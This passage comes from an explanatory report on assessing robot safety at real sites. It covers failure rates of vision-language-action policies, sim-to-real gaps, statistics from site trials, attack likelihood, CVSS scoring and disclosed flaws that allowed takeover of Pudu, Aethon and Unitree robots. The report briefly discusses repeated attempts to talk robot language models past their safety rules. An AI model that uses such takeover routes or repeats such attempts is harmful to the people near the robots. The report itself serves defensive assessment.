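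*ProGAL-VLA* (2026) reports that moderate changes of viewpoint cut OpenVLA's success rate to 1.2%. The paper presents a competing method, so its authors had a reason to show OpenVLA at its weakest. Real-robot trials in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) suggest that the damage depends on the task. With the camera in positions not covered in training, a robot succeeded in 5 of 30 trials of a task with headphones and a stand. With the paper's improved training, it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials of that task and in all 30 trials with a laptop lid, which is larger and needs less exact alignment.

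People are not good at guessing which changes matter. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested a grasping robot whose training included more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects and positions. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the robot's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by, which one might expect to cause more trouble, made little difference. The heights of a kitchen bench and a laboratory table could easily differ by a few centimetres.

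A robot asked to handle an unfamiliar object may also go for a more familiar one instead. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind used a video model to generate clips of how a robot would carry out its instructions. In one clip, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but went for a banana, a more familiar object. Such mistakes made up a significant portion of the failures with new objects in the clips. For an assessor, this is worse than a fumbled grasp, because the robot may take a loaded tray when the cook asked for an empty one.

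The gripper matters because it determines how firmly the robot holds things. *ROBOGATE* (2026) studied a simple pick-and-place task, found that success fell to 50% when the coefficient of friction dropped to 0.49, and recommends rubber-coated grippers. Reach can matter too. *RESET* (2026) describes fixed control programs run on several real robots. Two arms with a large working area succeeded in 91% and 95% of trials, while a third with shorter reach succeeded in 76%, partly because some layouts put objects near the limit of its reach.

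The evidence conflicts on whether the wording of an instruction matters. Fei and colleagues found that changing the instruction made little difference, and further experiments suggested that the models tended to ignore it completely. But *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that synonyms and changes of word order often led to a different action in the models it used as a baseline on a real robot. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also found lower success after substitutions such as "grab" for "pick". The results may differ because some test scenes allow only one sensible action, so a model can succeed without using the words. In a kitchen, a robot that ignores wording won't respond to "leave the one with the pan on it", while one that is sensitive to wording may act differently for each cook. The assessor should collect the phrases that staff actually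 use and test those.

Nearly all of these studies measure task success, and a fall in success does not necessarily mean a proportional rise in harm. A badly placed camera might make the gripper miss the tray altogether, which would lower the rate of spilled oil, or it might make the gripper hit the pan. A more capable robot can also do more harm in a trap scene, as π0 did in EnvTrap. So the assessor can take a large fall in success as a sign that the laboratory's failure rate no longer applies, but can't use it to estimate the new rate.

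### Predicting failures before installation

Testing a robot under every combination of bench, lamp and camera would take too long, so several teams have tried to predict the effects. Majumdar and colleagues start with pictures from the robot's cameras at the beginning of normal tasks. An image-editing model changes one feature, such as the colour of the light, and a second model checks that the edit looks right. The researchers then feed the edited picture to the robot's policy and measure how far the policy's internal representation of it lies from its representations of ordinary training pictures. If the distance exceeds a threshold, they count the picture as an anomaly. They set the threshold so that, under normal conditions, the share of anomalies matches the robot's known failure rate. The prediction for a changed condition is then

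predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited pictures counted as anomalies

The team checked the predictions for two policies under twelve changed conditions, running at least 20 real trials per policy in each condition and more than 500 in total. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method ranked the conditions fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 (1 is a perfect ranking). Part of the error comes from the real trials, since 20 trials give only a rough success rate. Even so, a method with errors this large can identify a bad bench height but cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 9%.

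Instead of editing pictures, an assessor could take them at the site with the robot's own cameras. When Majumdar and colleagues ran their detector on real pictures of the changed conditions, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, though they used only about a fifth as many pictures per condition. With either edited or real pictures, the method covers only what a camera can detect. A full pan and an empty one may look alike from the side, in which case the method would miss the difference in weight.

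The Google DeepMind team goes further and generates a video of the whole task. Its system takes the opening camera images, gets the next movements from the robot's policy, and uses a video model to produce the images that would follow. The policy then responds to those images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. The team compared the videos with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The system ranked the versions well, and it correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance most, new backgrounds less, and extra objects on the table least. For these changed conditions, predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86, but the predicted rates were too low.

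Testers can also use the same system to look for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. In one generated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand that was near the block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour on the real robot. The examples are evidence that the failures can happen, but the researchers don't report how often they do. The video model also makes its own mistakes, particularly when the robot handles small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

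### From simulation to a real robot

Many failure rates in test reports come from physics simulators, so the assessor needs to know how much the simulated rate differs from the real one. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five robot controllers on the same 45 layouts in simulation and then on a real low-cost arm. None of the controllers had trained on real data from that set-up, and the room was new to them.

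| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes code and uses Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The simulation ranked the five controllers correctly but overestimated the result for each, by 9 to 31 percentage points. A buyer choosing between controllers could rely on the ranking, with some caution because there were only five. An assessor needs accurate results, and no single correction would have produced them for all five. In the Google DeepMind study, the simulation underestimated the results instead.

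Hickok traced much of the gap on one group of tasks to the plastic bin, which was far lighter in reality than in the simulation and so moved more easily when the arm touched it. A simulated pan with the wrong weight could distort a test of spills in the same way. Simulated and real results differed in 67 of the 225 pairs of runs, and in 57 of those the robot succeeded in simulation but failed on the real table.

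*RESET* reports much closer agreement. After each real trial, the researchers reconstructed the layout in simulation from the first camera image and ran the same program there. The simulated outcome matched the real one in 95% of 80 trials on one robot and 90% on another. The fixed programs probably helped, because a learned policy can respond differently to small differences in an image. The researchers also knew each layout in detail, whereas nobody can know in that detail how a site's shelves will be arranged next month.

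A high correlation between estimated and real success rates can give too favourable an impression of how well a simulator predicts a robot's performance at a site. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used a learned world model to estimate the success rates of six policies over 540 evaluations, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. But the model received each policy's sequence of actions along with the opening image, so it only had to predict the results of those actions. An assessor wants to know which actions the robot will choose in a room it has not entered. Correlation also doesn't reveal a constant error. If a simulator put every robot's failure rate exactly ten percentage points too low, its estimates would still correlate perfectly with the real rates.

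A good result at one site does not guarantee one at the next, either. Hickok cites a study of five policies, with 1,115 real trials, in which the well-known simulator SIMPLER ranked robots inaccurately on new set-ups. Earlier work had found that its rankings matched real ones.

### Combining simulation with a few real trials

If a simulator is wrong by an unknown amount, real trials can be used to estimate the error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of scenes both ways and a large number in simulation only. The simplest version of their estimate is

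estimated real rate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired scenes

Suppose the simulated robot fails in 4% of 1,000 scenes. In 60 other scenes, the real robot fails six times (10%) and its simulated copy three times (5%). The correction is the difference, 5 percentage points, and adding it to the 4% gives an estimate of 9% for the real robot. The method also provides a confidence interval that accounts for how much the correction varies from scene to scene.

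Badithela and colleagues tried this on an arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired objects or scenes at a time, added hundreds of simulated ones, and scored partial as well as full success. For one policy, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method needed just over 25% fewer real trials than a test without simulation to reach the same precision. At a correlation of 0.59, it needed just over 20% fewer. In a third experiment the correlation was close to zero, and the simulations brought no benefit. A site therefore still has to run most of the real trials, and only the paired scenes will show whether the simulator was worth using.

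The guarantee also depends on how the assessor picks the scenes. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same statistical method, draws all its scenes from one distribution and selects those for real trials at random. If an integrator chooses the tidiest shelves for the real trials, the guarantee no longer applies to the interval. If the whole sample comes from a showroom, the estimate applies to the showroom and not necessarily to the site.

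### What a trial at the site can establish

The most direct check is to run the robot at the site, with people out of reach and harmless stand-ins for dangerous objects. Suppose it completes 60 tasks without an unsafe action. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

After 60 clean trials, one can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5%. At 200 tasks a day, that would still allow ten unsafe actions daily. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation of this limit. (The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 6%, because it splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends of the range.) The robot needs 299 clean trials to bring the limit below 1%, and almost 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%. With a single failure in 60 trials, the limit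 rises to about 7.7%.

At an overall failure rate of 1.1%, the robot in the packing hall has about a 52% chance of completing 60 ordinary tasks without a failure. At 8.9%, the robot in the kitchen has about a 0.4% chance. Sixty tasks without a failure would therefore be good evidence that the kitchen estimate was too high, but very weak evidence about the packing hall estimate. There is also only about a 6% chance that the 60 tasks in the packing hall would include even one trap.

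For this reason, an assessor worried about loaded trays should set some up on purpose, with cold water in place of oil, and record those trials separately. The staged trials show whether the laboratory's failure rate holds on this bench with this gripper, and the count of loaded trays in ordinary work shows how often that rate will apply. Combining staged and ordinary trials into a single percentage would repeat the fault in the half-and-half laboratory figure.

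The arithmetic is valid only if the team fixes the number of trials beforehand and reports all of them. If they start again after every failure until they get 60 clean trials, even a poor robot will pass eventually. Adjusting the robot after a failure is reasonable, but the earlier trials then belong to a different set-up. The team should also spread the trials over different trays, shifts and cooks.

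### Robots without a fixed job

A sceptic might object that this approach suits a machine with one job, but people buy a general-purpose robot so that it can do many. It may fetch trays today, and next week staff may ask it to clear a table or hold a door. Its profile changes whenever staff give it a new kind of task, so no list of conditions will be complete.

The objection is sound if the robot may do anything that anyone asks, but a deployer can restrict its use. Makers of self-driving vehicles declare an operational design domain, which sets out the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as certain roads and weather. A deployer could similarly limit a kitchen robot to fetching single items of under a kilogram from one marked shelf, with the lights on, in response to a fixed list of commands. The assessor then needs a profile only for those tasks, and can test most of it.

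*ROBOGATE* gives such limits for its pick-and-place robot: objects under 0.94 kilograms, a coefficient of friction above 0.49, and joint calibration within 0.01 radians. Numerical limits are easier to check than "light objects", but these would be too generous for hot oil. At the friction limit, the robot succeeds only half the time, so a site could stay within the limits and still see many failures.

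Ando would widen the idea into a "site envelope" that includes working routines, network quality, permissions and the limits of what the model can recognise, as well as physical surroundings. A hospital delivery robot may be in a corridor on its map but outside its envelope because the lifts are overloaded or the staff have changed their routine. Ando wants a robot to detect when it has left its envelope and then restrict what it does, hand over to a person or move to a state of minimum risk.

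Detection is the weak point of this reply. A robot that pulls out loaded trays because its model ignores what rests on them cannot be relied on to notice that a loaded tray lies outside its domain. The deployer needs some other way to enforce that limit, such as a scale under the shelf or a rack too shallow for anything to stand on a tray. An unenforced rule against fetching loaded trays does not change the share of trays that are loaded, which still depends on the cooks.

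Monitoring overall performance is a weak substitute. *ROBOGATE* recommends a warning when the success rate over the last 100 tasks falls by 5%. A robot that normally succeeds 90% of the time would set off this warning by chance in about 7% of separate runs of 100 tasks. But if traps in the packing hall rose from 0.1% to 1% of tasks, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.7 percentage points, and the warning would probably miss it. Counting the loaded trays would reveal the change much sooner.

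A narrow domain also takes away some of the versatility that made the robot attractive to the customer. The deployer can widen the domain one task at a time, counting the conditions again and running new trials for each addition. Ando suggests treating transfer to another site as a separate stage of evaluation after a pilot at the first, so a restaurant chain would have to repeat at least part of the work in its second kitchen.

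## How a site changes the likelihood of an attack

If an observer counts how often cooks carelessly leave a pan of oil on a tray in one month, the number will probably be similar the next month. But a person who wants the robot to spill the oil can put the pan there on purpose, and the count of careless cases does not help predict how often that will happen.

### Why attacks cannot be counted like accidents

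Attackers can choose when to act, so they can wait until a cook is within the robot's reach. Suppose someone is within reach for 10% of the robot's working time. If loaded trays turn up at random, about nine in ten accidental spills will happen with nobody close enough to be burned. For accidents, an assessor can multiply the chance of the trigger by the share of time in which someone is within reach, as long as the two are unrelated. For a deliberate attack in this kitchen, the same multiplication would understate the danger by up to a factor of ten.

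Attackers also repeat what works. Suppose a misleading instruction gets past a robot's safety training once in ten tries. Someone who makes seven independent attempts has about a 52% chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 22 has about a 90% chance. In practice, attackers keep the wording that came closest and improve it, so their attempts are not independent. A method that works on one robot will often work on every other robot with the same software. One intruder might therefore disable all the robots of a restaurant chain on the same evening, whereas accidents such as spills happen independently at each restaurant.

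Finally, attackers react to defences, whereas cooks will go on stacking pans the same way after the owner installs a firewall. An intruder who meets the firewall may try a maintenance contractor's account instead, or walk in and touch the robot. An assessor therefore can't reduce the estimated likelihood of an attack by the share of last year's attacks that a new measure would have stopped.

Three years without an attack are weak evidence that a site will remain safe, because the likelihood can rise as soon as someone publishes a flaw in the robot's software or the site dismisses an angry technician. Past frequency is more useful for ordinary working conditions. For example, if a robot has done three thousand tasks without encountering a loaded tray, the assessor can put a limit on how common such trays are. For attacks, the assessor has to judge who has the opportunity, what they would gain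 and how soon somebody would notice.

### Access, gain and discovery

The access an attacker needs depends on the kind of weakness. An attacker only has to reach the shelf to exploit a robot that pulls out loaded trays, but must be able to speak to the robot or put something in front of its cameras to mislead its model. Using a software flaw requires a connection to the robot or to a server that controls it. The table shows the access that is plausible at four kinds of site.

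| Site | Who can reach or speak to the robot | What an attacker might want | How misuse might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced packing cell | Staff with access, maintenance contractors | To stop the line, for money or revenge | Output stops within minutes |
| Restaurant | Staff, and customers if it serves tables | Money, or a joke | Food fails to arrive |
| Hospital ward | Staff, patients, visitors | Medicines, patient data, money | Staff miss a delivery, but may not notice someone watching through the camera |
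| Public lobby | Anyone who walks in | A joke, or an audience | Bystanders see it, but may think the robot is working normally |

The table has no column for who can connect to the robot, because walls and fences may not determine this. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that two researchers had found an apparent backdoor in the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese firm Unitree, that let anyone spy on customers around the world. Unless its owner had cut the connection, a Go1 in a locked laboratory was as exposed to an attacker abroad as one in a park. For other flaws, the attacker's distance from the robot matters. The security firm Recorded Future (2026) describes a critical flaw involving Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. An attacker who needs such a link has to get near the robot, which is easier in a lobby than in the middle of a large factory.

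The likelihood of an attack depends partly on what the intruder could gain. McKeon's article on flaws in hospital robots, *JekyllBot:5 Vulnerabilities Impact Mobile Robot Used in Healthcare*, points out that most attackers want money and have no incentive to harm patients or disrupt hospital operations. This makes a deliberate assault less likely, but an intruder might disrupt a hospital to demand payment, or injure someone by accident while moving a robot to get a door open.

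The sooner someone notices an attack, the fewer attempts the attacker gets. If a guard steps in after the second strange instruction, the person in the example above has had only two tries, each with a 10% chance of success, so the chance that at least one works is 19% instead of 90%. Network misuse can go unnoticed for much longer than a robot behaving oddly in front of people. According to SC Media, researchers discovered the hospital robot flaws while working at a customer's hospital, after one of them noticed unusual network traffic that seemed to come from lift and door sensors. A hospital where nobody checks network traffic would have missed that warning.

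### What a CVSS score measures

Software flaws often have a published score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The current specification is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams.

The product's maker or a third party usually sets the base score. Part of the score reflects how hard the flaw is to use, based on whether an attacker needs a network connection or physical contact, special conditions, an account, or help from an unwitting user. The rest reflects the damage to the secrecy, correctness and availability of the system's data and functions. FIRST calls this score "severity", so in CVSS the word covers ease of attack as well as harm. In machine safety, it means only how bad the harm would be.

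The base score deliberately leaves out the site. Scorers assume a reasonable worst case across the places where people use the product, and they assume the attacker knows everything about the flaw. If an attack works only with certain settings, they assume the system has those settings. A score of 9.8 therefore doesn't mean anyone is likely to attack a particular robot.

Customers can then adjust the score with two more groups of metrics. The threat metric records whether anyone has published or used a working attack. The environmental metrics describe the customer's own set-up. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of a piece of equipment that might be installed in a high-security government facility or provide public Wi-Fi at a music festival. The maker doesn't know where the equipment will be used, so only the customer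 can fill in the environmental metrics.

The guide works through a flaw that gives complete control of a network device and has a base score of 9.3. Putting the device behind a firewall lowers the score only to 8.7, since people on the inner network can still reach it. With several more protections, limited damage and no reported attack, the score falls to 0.1. A customer can therefore move a flaw's score across almost the whole scale, which gives one who badly wants to approve a robot plenty of room to understate the risk. FIRST recommends checking that protections work before counting them.

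An assessor who looks up a flaw will normally find none of this local information. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, publishes base scores and leaves environmental scores to the user. Threat information is also missing, and without it the calculation assumes by default that attackers have a working method, although FIRST's guide estimates that only 3% to 5% of catalogued flaws have known exploits.

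CVSS is also of little use when the weakness lies in the model's judgement, because it rates flaws in software, hardware and firmware. A visitor who moves a heavy pot onto the wrong shelf has not broken into any system, and the base score does not account for how many visitors can reach that shelf.

### Human injury in version 4.0

Critics complained that the previous version, CVSS 3.1, represented human safety poorly, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). In version 4.0, a customer can set an environmental metric to "Safety" if an attack could predictably injure someone, which raises the metric above its ordinary maximum. The maker can also state whether a flaw could injure people, but this entry is optional and never changes the score. FIRST warns that a blank entry doesn't mean there is no danger.

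Injury to people therefore affects the score only if the customer enters it. This sensibly leaves the decision to the organisation that knows who stands near the robot. But if a hospital copies the published base score, that score leaves out injury to its patients.

Even a completed score gives only a rough idea of the danger. "Safety" applies only to major injury or worse, and it has the same value for one broken arm as for several deaths. The scale also stops at 10, so a flaw that already scores 9.3 can rise by at most 0.7 points, however many people it endangers. A separate scheme from CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, makes finer distinctions. Its *Safety Impact* decision point covers injury separately and has a "catastrophic" level for multiple deaths and other extreme consequences, such as an immediate threat to public health.

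### Robots outside locked rooms

Robot security specialists had raised the problem of injury five years before CVSS 4.0. *Towards an Open Standard for Assessing the Severity of Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) proposed a Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) based on CVSS 3.0. Most of the team worked for Alias Robotics, a robot security company.

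In one assessment, a flaw that let outsiders control certain Robotis robots, most of them toys or teaching aids, had a CVSS base score of 9.1, which is rated "critical". Only demonstration code for an attack existed, so the score was multiplied by 0.94 and rounded up to 8.6, which lowered the rating to "high". Marking the robot's availability and the correctness of its data as especially important to the user then raised the score to 9.3, making it "critical" again. None of these scores took into account whether the robot could hurt anyone.

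Their other objection concerned physical access. CVSS 3.0 calculates how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw as

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

CVSS gives the attack vector a weight of 0.85 if an attacker can work over the internet and only 0.2 if they have to touch the machine. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues argued that the low weight assumes computers are in locked, monitored server rooms. Some robots work in closed industrial areas, but anybody can walk up to one in an airport. RVSS therefore has three weights for physical access. Applying them to the Robotis flaw shows how much the assumption matters, if we suppose that an attacker had to touch the robot and keep the rest of the CVSS base formula the same.

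| Access an attacker needs | Attack vector | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | 0.85 | 9.1 |
| Touch, under CVSS 3.0, at any site | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| Touch, under RVSS, in a public area | 0.62 | 8.1 |
| Touch, under RVSS, in a restricted area such as a hospital | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| Touch, under RVSS, in an isolated cell | 0.2 | 6.1 |

The full RVSS adds points for possible injury and raises the score of old flaws that the maker should have fixed by now. With those additions and a different assessment of how attackers reach the robot, the team scored the Robotis flaw 7.7 instead of 9.1.

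The argument about locked rooms is convincing, but RVSS wrongly includes the type of location in the base score, which is supposed to be the same for every customer. The team chose "restricted" for the Robotis machines because people keep them in places such as homes, so the score would be wrong for the same robot on show in a museum. The team also chose the weights itself, so the one-point gap between a public and a restricted area doesn't measure how many more attacks a lobby will see. Hospitals are listed as restricted, although they admit visitors to many of their corridors.

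CVSS 4.0 now accounts for injury, but it still treats physical access as the hardest kind to get, on the grounds that more people can usually reach a flaw over a network. Customers can change the access value to suit their site, but none of the four options means that any passer-by can touch the device, so someone assessing a robot in a lobby has to record that separately. China's standard for service robots, GB/T 45502-2025, takes a different approach. It sets five levels of protective capability, according to *From Perception to Action*, a summary by the security vendor VicOne. Buyers can use these levels to compare robots, but the levels don't show who will be near a robot at a particular site.

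### One flaw in several workplaces

In August 2025, the researcher BobDaHacker disclosed a flaw in the platform that manages robots made by the Chinese company Pudu Robotics. BobDaHacker wrote in *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (2025) that the flaw affected the company's entire range of robots, which are used in restaurants, hospitals, hotels, offices and shops. Red Hot Cyber reported in *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker's home* (2025) that an attacker could send the robots anywhere and make them carry out arbitrary commands. Most details come from the researcher's own account.

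An attacker could have used the same access differently at different sites. In a restaurant, they could have diverted meals or shut down all the robots, costing the business income and annoying customers. In an office, Red Hot Cyber reports, they could have used a FlashBot, a model that can take lifts, to damage office systems or steal confidential information. A missing delivery would matter more in a hospital. If its robot carried medicines, an attacker could have sent them to the wrong floor, or parked the robot where staff needed to push a bed through.

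Because the flaw was in a shared management platform, a locked door at the site would not have stopped an outsider from reaching the robot. The sites differed in what an intruder stood to gain and how quickly staff would have noticed the intrusion. Diners soon complain when their food disappears, but office staff might not notice a robot taking a slightly longer route past a meeting room.

Pudu's customers may have been the last to learn of the weakness. The researcher first wrote to Pudu on 12 August, got no reply, and contacted more than 50 employees on 21 August. Nobody took the warning seriously until the researcher contacted Pudu's customers, including the Japanese restaurant chains Skylark and Zensho. For at least nine days, a restaurant manager could have estimated the risk carefully and still missed the easiest way for an attacker to gain access.

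In a hospital, similar access could let an attacker take control of robots. Cynerio (2022), a company that sells security for medical devices, disclosed five flaws affecting Aethon's TUG robots, which deliver medicines and supplies, open doors and travel by lift. In its advisory *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave the worst flaw a base severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and warned that an attacker could gain full control of the robots' functions. Cynerio's lead researcher said in a media statement that an attack needed very little skill, as quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cynerio detects JekyllBot:5 vulnerabilities in Aethon TUG smart autonomous robots*.

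The 9.8 severity score was the same for every hospital, whether its robots carried bed linen or strong painkillers and whether or not outsiders could reach the server. Aethon evidently thought these local differences mattered, because it checked that firewalls were active at every location. According to the CISA advisory, no known public exploit targeted the flaws. An assessor in 2022 could reasonably have rated an attack as easy for anyone who could connect, but unlikely at a hospital with a well-isolated network.

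Owners can publish their own assessments of the risk at their sites. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes another Unitree flaw from 2025, and quotes the company as saying that it had completed most of the fixes. ZHAW, a Swiss university, had bought a Unitree humanoid, and its *How secure are robots?* explains why that research robot was still secure. Both claims can be true, because a robot model may have a serious flaw that nobody can exploit at a particular site. But the university was judging its own purchase, and its conclusion would not apply if the robot went to a trade fair.

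A feature that is useful in a laboratory can be dangerous in a public place. A robotics engineer quoted in Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* said that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots had gone to research, education and consumer users in the previous year. The company often shipped them with remote login and low-level control switched on, because developers need both. In a public place, these functions could let a stranger take over the robot.

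### The sixty-to-one claim

If ordinary use causes sixty times as much expected harm as attacks, as Wedd claimed, most sites could treat everything above as a minor matter. Failure-First sets out the arithmetic in a post on its website. The imagined robot receives one instruction a minute. In 1% of cases the surroundings make the instruction dangerous, and the system catches 90% of those. Someone attacks the robot once every 100 hours, with a 10% chance of success. The hourly rates are

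ordinary use: 60 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.06 unsafe actions

attacks: 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 unsafe actions

Expected harm from other causes is 60 times that from attacks, so a perfect defence against attacks would remove only 1.6% of the total.

This holds only if the average accident and the average successful attack do equal harm, but the post describes attacks as high in severity and accidents as variable. The calculation also leaves out whether anyone is within reach when an unsafe action happens. If people are nearby 10% of the time and accidents happen at random, only a tenth of accidents can hurt anyone, but an attacker can wait until someone is nearby. The 10% success rate comes from attempts to talk language models out of their safety rules, whereas a software flaw that gives direct control may work every time.

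With those two changes, ordinary use leads to 0.006 dangerous events an hour and attacks lead to 0.01. The ratio is 0.6 to 1, and a perfect defence against attacks would remove more than 60% of the harm. Failure-First claims that its general conclusion holds even if an input is wrong by a factor of ten. That is correct for any single input, since a ratio of 60 to 1 would fall to 6 to 1, but two such errors that both lower the ratio would reverse the result.

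Other corrections support the claim. The models in EnvTrap caused a hazard in more than 80% of dangerous layouts, so a robot that catches 90% of such layouts would be far better than those models. If the robot missed 80% instead of 10%, the original ratio would rise from 60 to 480. An attack every 100 hours is also a lot for most robots, as the post concedes, since it means nearly 90 attempts a year on a robot that runs continuously.

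No single ratio can apply to every site, because the number of attempts depends on who has access to the robot. The table's figures for the fenced cell and the lobby are invented for comparison.

| | Failure-First's inputs | Fenced cell | Public lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions per hour | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Share dangerous in context | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those missed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
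| Unsafe actions from ordinary use, per 1,000 hours | 60 | 6 | 2 |
| Attack attempts per 1,000 hours | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Successful attacks per 1,000 hours, at 10% | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Ordinary use to attacks | 60 to 1 | 600 to 1 | 1 to 5 |
| Share removed by a perfect defence | 1.6% | 0.2% | 83% |

Many of the attempts in the lobby would come from teenagers trying to make the robot do something silly, so the average successful attempt there might do little harm. Accounting for this would move the ratio back towards ordinary use. The assessor has to make this kind of correction for each site, using estimates of who visits it.

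The post's broader warning is still useful. In the fenced cell, a test programme that looked only for attacks would miss nearly all the expected harm, and no plausible correction to the inputs would change that. But the calculation covers only one robot at a time, so it leaves out the possibility of an intruder taking control of a whole fleet.

### Why an attack estimate needs a date

The likelihood of an attack can change overnight even if nothing at the site does, unlike the share of loaded trays in a kitchen, which changes when the cooks change their habits. FIRST notes that publishing easy instructions for an attack adds people without much skill to the pool of potential attackers. Its threat metric therefore rises from "unreported" through "proof of concept" to "attacked", and it advises customers to update the metric as often as they can.

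In 2026, AI systems made it easier to find and exploit flaws. If an older assessment called an attack unlikely because it took rare skill or months of work, that reasoning is now weaker, even if the robot has not changed. Statements such as CISA's remark about public exploits describe what was known when they were made, so an assessor who repeats one should give its date and check whether it still holds.

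The estimate should also name the software version and the connections that the assessor assumed. An update can remove a flaw, and a new remote-support service can open another route for an attack. The advisory on Aethon's robots lists only control server versions before 24 as affected, so a hospital has to check which version it runs to know whether the score of 9.8 applies.

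## Who can be hurt, and how badly

The assessor has to estimate how many of the robot's unsafe actions will happen when someone is close enough to be hurt, and what harm they would do to that person. Hot oil, for example, can burn a cook only if she is close enough when it spills, whether a colleague was careless or an intruder planned the spill.

Who is "in reach" depends on the hazard. An arm can strike only people within range of its gripper or anything it holds, but the contents of a dropped pan can splash people farther away. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit anyone within about 1.7 metres if it falls over, and this zone moves with the robot as it walks. The assessor should mark out a separate zone for each hazard before recording how often people enter it.

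### How often someone is in reach

The simplest estimate of exposure is the share of the robot's working time during which someone is in the zone. An observer with a stopwatch can measure it, or a floor scanner can record it for weeks. If people's movements are unrelated to the robot's failures, someone will be in the zone for the same share of its unsafe actions.

People often approach a robot because something has gone wrong. On a packing line, workers may stay away from the robot for most of the shift, then lean in to free a jammed carton when goods have piled up in ways the robot handles badly. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 hours on such a line.

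| | Hours | Time with someone in reach | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions with someone in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 990 | 1% | 80 | 0.8 |
| Clearing jams | 10 | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.6% | 100 | 12.8 |

An assessor who used the average of 1.6% would expect one or two of the 100 unsafe actions to happen near a person. Treating jams separately gives 12.8, eight times as many. It also shows which measure would help most. Switching the robot off before anyone clears a jam would prevent up to 12 of these events, while keeping everyone away during normal running would prevent at most 0.8.

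The calculation behind the last column is

unsafe actions near people = Σ (unsafe actions in the condition × share of time someone is in reach in that condition)

The assessor can use the lines of the operational profile as the conditions. This sometimes lowers the estimate. For example, if a robot misreads its surroundings mostly at night, when the hall is empty, an average across all conditions overstates the danger.

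Other tasks can't be done without a person within reach. A robot that hands cups to patients may spend most of its day alone in a corridor, but a patient is next to it whenever it spills a cup during a handover. Shows are similar, because the robot makes its widest movements in front of its largest audience. Mint reported that a humanoid had kicked a small child during a performance in China. Humanoid makers said they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids. That is weak evidence of safety as long as many of the robots work apart from people, like those the US maker Agility has placed inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

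Some hazards also remain after the robot has moved on. Suppose it spills oil on a kitchen floor, the oil stays there for ten minutes, and people walk across that spot at random about 12 times an hour. If each crossing takes five seconds, someone is on the spot less than 2% of the time. But the chance that at least one person crosses it before anyone cleans it up is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. For a spill, the assessor should count the people who cross while it is there, not only those present when it happens.

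The record should also show who these people are, such as packers, patients or children.

### Limits on force and pressure

Engineers can use measured limits for direct contact between a robot and a person. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, covers robots that share a workspace with people. According to the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, its guiding idea is that where contact is allowed, accidental contact must not cause pain or injury.

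The limits depend on the part of the body and the kind of contact. In clamping, the robot traps a body part against something that cannot give way, such as a wall, and the force continues. In a brief blow, the person or the robot recoils and the force soon falls. Researchers writing for DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, began with the hypothesis that people tolerate more force when the contact is shorter. For most of the body, ISO/TS 15066 allows twice as much force in a blow as in clamping, but it allows no blows to the face.

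| Part of the body | Clamping | Brief blow |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | Not allowed |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |

A force of 110 newtons (N) is roughly the weight of 11 kilograms. The specification also limits pressure, because the same force hurts more when it acts on a smaller area. The pressure limit for clamping the abdomen is 140 N per square centimetre. A part that presses with 110 N on less than about 0.8 square centimetres exceeds this limit, even though the force is allowed.

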